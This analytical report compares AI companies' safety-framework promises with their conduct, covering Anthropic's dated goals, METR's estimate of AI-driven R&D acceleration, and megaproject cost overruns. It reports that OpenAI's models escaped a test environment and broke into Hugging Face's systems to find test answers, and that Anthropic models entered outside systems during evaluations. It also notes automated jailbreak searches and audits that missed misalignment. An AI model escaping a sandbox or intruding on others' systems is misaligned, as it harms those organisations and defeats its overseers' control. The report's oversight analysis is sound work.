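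The kind of failure seems to depend on how precisely the company wrote the promise. All three promises in the "changed first" group come from Anthropic, whose commitments were specific enough that it had to change the text to avoid breaking them. The four disputes concern Google, OpenAI and xAI, and all arise from loose wording. A company that writes vaguely may therefore have a better record than one that writes precisely, even if both behave the same way.

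### Anthropic's dated goals

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the roadmap's goals as non-binding and presents the roadmap as partial compensation for the commitments Anthropic dropped. But the goals have target dates, and Anthropic says how confident it is of meeting some of them, so outsiders can score them as forecasts. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the goals the company has closed.

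| Goal | Target | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Met, logged April 2 |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | Met on March 29 |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None given | Met, logged July 8 |
| Study what working under extreme security would involve | May 15, moved to September 30, 2026 | None given | Altered, then largely met |
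| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None given | Met |
| Check training and models against Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly missed, then retired |
| Automate the search for jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Met on October 6, 2026 |

Anthropic met five of the seven goals, although its log does not show whether the policy proposals were a few days late. It postponed the study of extreme security ten days before the deadline and moved the staff to broader security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It later said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the study, but had given less attention to physical security.

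The clearest shortfall was on an alignment goal involving Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic's models should behave. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data regularly for conflicts with the document. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. It also did less testing of its safety arguments than it had intended, such as trying its audits on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic retired the goal on October 19, which was 18 days after the target date, and said it was reconsidering which alignment goals would be most effective. No dated alignment goal has replaced it.

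The jailbreak goal had a much clearer test. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could find ways round its filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. The comparison covered only biological weapons, although the goal had also mentioned chemical ones. Anthropic chose the test, ran it and judged the result, but an outsider could at least understand what counted as success.

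The results don't yet show whether Anthropic's confidence is well calibrated. It met both goals in which it had expressed high confidence throughout, but these only required writing a report and starting some projects. A company with a 70% chance of meeting each goal would meet both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The five goals still open include harder ones, such as automating investigations of cyberattacks and monitoring all critical AI development inside the company, both due on January 1, 2027.

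Some of these will also be hard for outsiders to check. The largest security goal, due in July 2027, is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, but Anthropic redacts parts of the public Roadmap. Anthropic can meet another goal by either publishing a proposal for governments on the pace of AI development or explaining why it decided against one.

### When the harm falls outside the rules

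A company can keep every promise in its framework and still cause harm that the framework does not address. Two sets of incidents in 2026 tested this. METR listed cyber operations among the risks in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic had set no formal threshold for them. Anthropic dropped its references to cyber operations in version 3.0, from February 2026.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out its usual filters in order to measure the most they could do. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but staff on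 call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. These models were also running without cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment, run by a third party, that had left the models with internet access.

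OpenAI's framework covered cybersecurity, but its main protection for a model rated High was a ban on deploying it without adequate safeguards. The ban did not apply to the break-in because it happened during an internal test. OpenAI said it would review the incident under the framework after completing its investigation.

Anthropic's main policy no longer addressed cyberattacks as a separate risk, though the company used its regular risk reports to assess whether its models might commit serious sabotage. Anthropic had also published a less well-known document in December 2025, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control.

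A grader checking which risks each policy listed would have rated OpenAI above Anthropic, yet both companies had similar incidents. The stage at which the protections applied mattered more. Companies test models for dangerous abilities so that they can recognise in time when a model reaches a threshold. They often remove safeguards for these tests, so the testing needs its own protections. Anthropic also failed to detect a problem before release, acknowledging that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

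### The White House commitments

The broadest study of whether AI companies keep their promises examines an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. These covered matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gives a company a point for each one that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

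The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). IBM scored 53%, NVIDIA and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Palantir, Inflection, Stability AI and Scale AI each scored 37%, and Apple 13%.

Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. Two people awarding points at random, at the same average rate, would agree about half the time, so the initial scoring depended considerably on judgement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments. They ask, for example, what would count as satisfactory progress on "advancing privacy".

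Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure is possible. No company satisfied more than two of the three indicators, so even if the other five had each satisfied two, the average would have been 20.8%.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Most of the commitments did not require disclosure, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some high scores are also uninformative. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated media was 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other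 conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of abuse. The 53% average is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI companies keep their promises.

Stelling and colleagues also graded the frameworks of eight of these companies, and their ranking is similar to the one from the White House scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. This is only limited evidence that companies with better frameworks keep more of their promises. The White House scores cover conduct before 2025 and the framework grades come from 2026, so the grades did not predict that conduct. Companies also score higher in both studies for publishing detailed documents, which could produce much of the correlation by itself.

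## What happened when a threshold for AI-driven research was reached?

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research and development (R&D). The company first set such a threshold in October 2024 and had reworded it four times before it applied.

### Five wordings in 21 months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the company's original threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 once it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. AI R&D-5 concerned the pace of the whole field, measured by effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic would treat AI R&D-5 as crossed if it observed or projected the effective compute of the world's most capable model growing as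 much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024.

Anthropic estimated the average growth by multiplying three yearly factors: 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms, and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. The product is about 35, so two years of growth is 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If the true figure was 2, the threshold should have been about 550.

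At the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 security standard and write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. At AI R&D-5, it needed at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop states from stealing the model's weights. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

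Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with a single one, which applied once Anthropic determined that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Previously, doubt about whether a model had reached a threshold had been enough. The policy also moved protection against well-resourced attackers, including states, from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

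Readers pointed out that the new wording was ambiguous, because "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified capabilities and gave two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

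The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), addressed cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose, with invented figures, that progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5, but help from AI kept it at 10. The pace is double what Anthropic would otherwise expect, but it has not increased. Anthropic decided that this should not count because it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. Progress now also had to be double the fastest rate that Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The trend also had to seem "likely" to bring further acceleration if it continued, whereas version 3.1 had required only that it "could".

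| Version | Threshold | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI R&D-4: automate an entry-level researcher's work | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case |
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI R&D-5: two years of 2018–2024 scaling in one year | At least ASL-4 security, probably with an affirmative case |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better jailbreak testing, and risk reports with external review |
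| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff, or progress is double the rate expected without AI | Same plan |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest earlier sustained rate | Same plan |

The July changes have a sensible rationale, and Anthropic explained them openly. The changes also made the second route harder to satisfy just as the company was approaching it.

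### What "twice as fast" means

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares a year's growth. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold.

Researchers' productivity could double without having this effect, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power for experiments. Productivity is also hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models help its staff as much as a fourfold speed-up in all their work would.

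The larger difficulty is estimating how fast Anthropic's models would have improved without AI's help. The company can measure how fast they are improving, but some of the extra speed may come from more staff or computing power. It would have to subtract that contribution before crediting AI with the rest.

### From "not crossed" to "plausible"

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The report included much of what an affirmative case would have contained, though Anthropic did not consider such a case compulsory.

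Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4. Anthropic must have been preparing such a thorough rewrite for longer than that, so the timing does not show that the difficulty caused the removal. But the removal meant that the company never had to say whether a later model had crossed that threshold.

Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy put the catastrophic risk from automated R&D at "very low". METR examined that section with access to some non-public material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

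The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code in its production systems and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but less confidently than before. Its models had scored so high on the best task-based tests that the tests could no longer distinguish between them.

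*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public version could not tell how close the company was to its own threshold.

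### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published two assessments on November 5. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much Anthropic's AI R&D had sped up. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged what Anthropic had written in August.

Between August 12 and October 29, METR had several researchers at Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the researchers saw performance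 data for unreleased models but had no unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR measured the acceleration with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. From all its evidence, METR also estimated a factor of about 2 for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

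The estimate depends heavily on how the analysis is done, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower. Because 2 lies well inside all three ranges, the measurements cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

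METR then tried to estimate how much of the speed-up AI had caused. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this judgement substantially uncertain.

AI's share of the increase can affect whether the threshold has been met. Suppose progress has doubled from 1 unit a year to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 units, so the actual pace is only 1.67 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). In this example, Anthropic has doubled its historical rate but not the rate it would have achieved today without AI. The policy sets the threshold at double "the rate we'd expect" without AI, but does not make clear whether the expected rate should reflect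 today's larger staff and computing budget. If it should, even METR's central figures would fall short of the threshold.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because METR regards the threshold as an early warning. A company's research can speed up before its models are able or inclined to cause a catastrophe. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

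Outsiders can check little of this. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because methods for faster AI research would be dangerous if careless developers had them. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions had affected its report, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

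Anthropic had given METR less access for an earlier review of a different section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing. METR saw far more for the November assessments, but much of what it learned could not be made public.

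### The determination

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it disclosed that the threshold had been met, and removed a statement that none of its current models exceeded it.

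Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not based on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was dated the previous day. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff.

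As Zinner argues, both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the determination concerns a trend across models. Under version 3.0, the threshold depended on what a single model could do. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has been able to reach it through its pace of progress alone, so testing any one model may not show that the threshold has been crossed.

There is a good argument for acting on expectations. Anthropic noted in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmark scores show that research has sped up, the research has already happened and the next models may be well under way, so a company that waited for conclusive scores would probably take precautions too late. Declaring the crossing early gives Anthropic more time to prepare if its forecast is right, and mainly leads to some unnecessary caution if it is wrong.

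A forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss because of the redactions.

The company's financial incentives are also mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the first version of the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan, which would make a faster pace attractive to investors. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, writing for the Chinese news site DoNews about the November 2 version, notes that the disclosure supports the company's claim to a technical lead but also warns of safety constraints that could slow its business. Neither incentive shows that the determination was wrong, but both are reasons for someone outside the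 company to examine the underlying forecasts.

### What the crossing changed

The immediate effects were small. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Much of the plan for the threshold overlapped with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic had already met its goals on security projects and jailbreak testing. But the plan's "eyes on everything" measure was not due until January 1, 2027. Under this measure, Anthropic would log all critical AI development and use AI to look for threats from staff and models. The threshold was therefore reached before one of the main safeguards meant to accompany it was due.

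The plan also includes external review, but it is unclear what would trigger it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must complete a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. A determination about future models may not make any existing model highly capable. Anthropic can still commission such reviews voluntarily. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next report is due by mid-February 2027.

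Anthropic would have to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make the same argument. Anthropic must then match their protections. Neither rule requires a delay when a rival is close behind and its safety measures are weak or unknown, which is when Anthropic's earlier promise to pause unilaterally would have mattered most.

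According to 杨, Anthropic said in the November 2 filing that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely on its own, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. It was considering a policy change meant to preserve human control.

Under version 2.1, crossing the AI R&D-5 threshold would have required Anthropic either to have security against states or to restrict deployment and further training until it had dealt with the risk. The November determination does not prove that Anthropic would have crossed that threshold, because the two use different measures and baselines. But the older policy attached a much firmer consequence to a similar event.

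### What a reader could have foreseen in 2025

A careful reader of version 2.1 could have found several weak points. Anthropic would judge for itself whether it had crossed the threshold, using a number based partly on an informal estimate. It had not yet specified what ASL-4 security involved, and it had just dropped its promise to define that level early.

A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and make a case to the US government for regulation. The board could also change the rest of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic author writing in a personal capacity pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, though readers could easily think it had bound itself to them.

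The reader could even have anticipated a crossing declared based on a forecast, because AI R&D-5 already covered projected progress. But the reader could not have told from the wording when this would happen, or that Anthropic would drop the entry-level researcher threshold just as it was becoming hard to rule out that models had reached it. The wording also gave little reason to expect the company to keep a version of the higher threshold but remove most of what made it binding.

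Outside scrutiny turned out better than the 2025 text implied. Version 2.1 promised only advice from external experts and a roughly annual check that Anthropic was following its own procedures. Anthropic eventually gave an outside organisation eleven weeks of access to internal data and left it free to disagree in public. Someone grading that version on its wording alone would have given Anthropic too much credit for a security requirement it later withdrew, and would not have expected this much scrutiny.

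## How far do megaprojects depart from their plans, and does outside appraisal help?

Few AI companies have had to act on a capability threshold, so there is not yet enough evidence to judge how often plans of this kind go wrong. Organisations have, however, finished thousands of large construction and IT projects, and researchers have compared the results with the plans. Like a safety framework, the business case for a railway or a dam describes what an organisation will do years ahead and is usually written by people who want it approved.

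### What the plans got wrong

A megaproject typically costs a billion dollars or more and takes many years to build. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar at Oxford, has led much of the research on megaprojects. The first large study, in 2002, covered 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Their average cost was $349 million, so many were too small to count as megaprojects. The sample grew to 806 projects by 2012 and 2,062 by 2016. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86% of transport projects cost more than their budgets, and that the average overrun was 28% after inflation.

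The size of the error depends on the type of project. Most of the averages below come from a review of the field, *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025). The figures for roads and for demand come from *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014).

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% | |
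| Dams | 96% | 45% over schedule |
| IT | 73% | |
| Rail | 40% (44.7% in older data) | Demand 51.4% below forecast |
| Roads | 20.4% | Half of demand forecasts wrong by more than 20% |

Errors in cost and demand compound. A railway with both of the older average errors would cost 1.447 times its budget and carry 0.486 times the expected traffic, so its cost per passenger would be about three times the planned figure (1.447 ÷ 0.486).

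Some projects overrun their budgets by far more than the average. About one in six large IT projects is an outlier, and these cost three times their budgets on average. The British health service's IT system went over budget by 400–700% and the Sydney Opera House by 1,400%. The Channel Tunnel's promoters told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80% over budget, and revenue was half the forecast.

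Flyvbjerg also estimates that about one megaproject in a thousand meets its targets for cost, time and benefits together. The figure comes from assuming that one in ten succeeds on each target and multiplying the three rates (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), not from counting projects. This is valid only if the three outcomes are independent, but delays raise costs, and Flyvbjerg links each extra year to an overrun about 4.6 percentage points higher. If the same projects tended to meet all three targets, the true share could be as high as one in ten. Multiplying probabilities for the four conditions for a safety framework could lead to the same error.

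### Optimism or deception?

Researchers who blame human judgement for these errors offer two main explanations. The first is optimism bias, in which planners sincerely believe their overoptimistic forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that planners take an "inside view", estimating from the details of their own project and paying too little attention to how similar projects turned out. The second is strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits because an honest estimate might lose them the funding.

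Admissions by people involved in projects are good evidence that deception happens, though they do not show how common it is. One American planner told the researcher Martin Wachs about repeatedly raising passenger forecasts and cutting cost estimates to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment".

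Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest mistakes should produce overestimates about as often as underestimates. In their data, underestimates were so much more common that chance alone would produce such an imbalance less than one time in a thousand. But this test cannot distinguish optimism from deception, since both push estimates down.

It also does not fully rule out honest, unbiased error, because governments choose which projects to build. Suppose two equally good railway schemes would each cost $100 million. Honest estimators are equally likely to put each one at $90 million or $110 million, and the government funds whichever looks cheaper. Both estimates come out high a quarter of the time. In the other three-quarters of cases, the government funds a scheme priced at $90 million, which then goes over budget although no estimator was biased. With three schemes to choose from, the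 share that goes over budget rises to seven-eighths. Flyvbjerg describes a related effect as the "survival of the unfittest", in which the projects with the most flattering estimates win approval.

Better tests look at what the planners knew and what they stood to gain. It is evidence of deception if an internal document gives a higher estimate than the published one, or if errors shrink when the estimator has to pay for them. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) cites a British review that found an average overrun of 47% on conventionally procured projects and 1% on privately financed ones. Sincere optimism should affect private investors too, so the gap points towards incentives. However, the review included only 11 privately financed projects, and it attributed their smaller overruns to the greater care that such contracts demand as well as the transfer of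 risk to private firms.

The term "optimism bias" can be confusing because the British Treasury uses it for the measured gap between estimates and results, whatever the cause. A British "optimism-bias uplift" therefore corrects for deception as well as sincere optimism.

### The dispute over the figures

In 2018, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui published a paper that called several of these findings myths. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. Both sides were bad-tempered, but the exchange raised real questions about how to compare a plan with its result.

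Researchers disagree about which budget to use as the baseline for measuring overruns. Flyvbjerg's research group uses the budget at the time of the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred the budget at the signing of the construction contract, which may come years later. If a government approves a project at $100 million, signs a contract at $130 million and pays $140 million, the overrun is 40% by the first method and about 8% by the second. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept the later baseline for judging contractors. They are right to use the earlier one for judging whether decision-makers had good information, because a contract signed afterwards cannot have informed the decision.

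The critics also said that the original sample was unrepresentative and too small, and that it should have contained 383 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that they acknowledged in 2002 that the sample was probably unrepresentative. They expect it to understate overruns, because well-managed projects are more likely to keep and release good data. They are right that sample size need not grow with the size of a large population. But their claim that any sample is big enough once a result is statistically significant holds only if the sampling was sound. A significance test cannot correct the bias in a sample that depends on who agreed to release data, and confidentiality agreements often prevent outsiders from checking the sample.

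Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited an Australian think tank, the Grattan Institute, which found overruns on only 34% of 542 projects. The reply identifies serious problems with that figure. The institute had removed 56 extreme cases and, where it lacked data on early costs, assumed there was no early overrun. Of the 51 projects for which the institute collected data by hand, 65% went over budget, by an average of 52%. Love's own earlier study had found overruns on 55 of 58 Australian projects, even when measured from the contract.

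The two sides disagree most about causes. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame scope changes and project complexity. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that these raise costs but say the root cause is bias, because planners keep underestimating them despite having seen them many times before. This explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, because almost any repeated underestimate can count as bias.

There is strong evidence that large projects usually exceed their approved budgets, but the explanation is less certain. Cantarelli and colleagues call the science "far from settled". Most of the studies they reviewed found optimism bias plausible, but others found no sign of it or found that estimators were too pessimistic. Their judgement carries some weight because people from both sides of the debate wrote the review. Cantarelli co-wrote the 2018 reply, and co-author Jeffrey Pinto has published criticisms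 of Flyvbjerg's approach.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate without first settling why estimates go wrong. It takes the "outside view", replacing the planners' judgement of how risky their project is with the record of similar finished projects. Here is how it would work for a railway that its planners expect to cost $1 billion:

1. Choose the reference class. The forecaster collects finished railways that are similar enough to be informative and numerous enough to show a pattern. This example uses ten, though a real class should be larger.
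2. Build the distribution of errors. For each railway, the forecaster compares the final cost with the budget at approval and puts the overruns in order: −5%, 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45%, 50%, 60%, 68% and 120%.
3. Pick an acceptable chance of overrun. A government with many projects may accept 50%, because savings on some will help to pay for others. One that is building a single railway may want 20% or 10%.
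4. Apply the uplift. Half of the ten overruns exceed 40%, so a 50% chance requires a budget of $1.4 billion. Only one exceeds 68%, so a 10% chance requires $1.68 billion.

The ten overruns are invented, but they give the same two uplifts as the real rail data that Cantarelli and colleagues cite. Even the method's cautious budget would be $520 million too small if the new railway overran as badly as the worst of the ten, which would bring its cost to $2.2 billion.

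A broad class of projects, such as "transport", mixes very different risks, while a narrow one may contain too few cases to give reliable odds. A new kind of project may have no close match. Cantarelli and colleagues mention a proposal to forecast the cost of fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built, from other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

Sponsors can also game the method. If they know the government will add 40%, they can submit an estimate of $714 million for the same railway and end up with a budget of $1 billion, as if there had been no correction. An uplift based on sponsors' past behaviour works only if that behaviour stays the same or someone independent checks the original estimate.

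A single result is weak evidence of whether such a forecast was good. The planners of Edinburgh's tram at first used a budget that was supposed to leave a 20% chance of overrun, and the tram cost more. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui took this as a failure of the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that one in five such budgets can be expected to be too low, and that the planners later went back to conventional estimating. The reply is fair, but by the same reasoning one project finishing within budget would not prove that the method works, so judging it takes many forecasts and outcomes.

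### Britain's uplifts

In 2003, the British government made reference class forecasting compulsory for Treasury projects above £40 million and Department for Transport projects above £5 million. The rule followed the review that Park cites, which found an average overrun of 38% on 50 large public projects over 20 years.

Park studied 107 transport projects, each costing more than $100 million, that governments approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. Thirty-nine were British and 68 were American. Planners of the American projects had estimated costs with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model of the project many times with varying assumptions. The average British overrun was 5%, down from 38% in the earlier review. The British government had aimed to give projects a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% did so. In the United States, the aim was a 70% chance, and 53% of projects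 stayed within budget.

The fall from 38% to 5% is less impressive than it looks. The 38% comes from a separate study of public projects in general, whereas 35 of the 39 projects behind the 5% were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns. Park also excluded cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete.

The uplift can also reduce the measured overrun without lowering the final cost. A project with a budget of £100 million and a final cost of £138 million has an overrun of 38%. If an uplift had raised the budget to £131 million, the same final cost would have been an overrun of only 5%. Parliament and the public would have had a more realistic price from the start, which is the main purpose of the method, but the smaller overrun would not show that the builders had controlled their costs any better.

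Comparing Britain with the United States helps to allow for general improvements in construction and estimating, but the difference between the countries is modest. Without adjustment, average overruns were 5.3% in Britain and 7.7% in the United States. Park calculated that if British budgets had been as cautious as the American ones were meant to be, British projects would have come in 4.7% under budget on average. The gap was statistically significant for all projects (p = 0.03) but not for roads alone (p = 0.09). Britain's 62% success rate is also only weak evidence that it beat its own 50% target, since 39 tosses of a fair coin would give a result at least that good about one time in ten.

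Individual British projects remained unpredictable, ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over, and their results varied more than those of the American projects. The uplifts may have corrected the average, but they gave little protection against an unexpectedly large overrun on a particular project.

### Norway's outside reviewers

As well as using statistics, Norway has since 2000 required external consultants to examine the cost estimate for almost every large state project before Parliament approves it. The threshold for review was 500 million kroner (about €60 million) until 2011, when the government raised it to 750 million. The Ministry of Finance selects the consultants by competition and excludes any who have already worked on the project.

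*The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) describes the process. The responsible agency gives the consultants its management plan, a complete cost estimate and at least two possible contract strategies. The consultants look for likely problems and produce their own estimate, including a range of uncertainty. Parliament then normally sets a spending limit slightly below the amount that should be enough in 85% of cases. The agency gets a lower working budget, which should be enough in about half of cases, and needs a ministry's consent to exceed it. This stops the agency from treating the reserve between the two amounts as money to spend.

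In 2005, Norway added an earlier review of whether a project is the right solution. By the time the final estimate is ready, a ministry may have spent years on one design and be reluctant to consider another.

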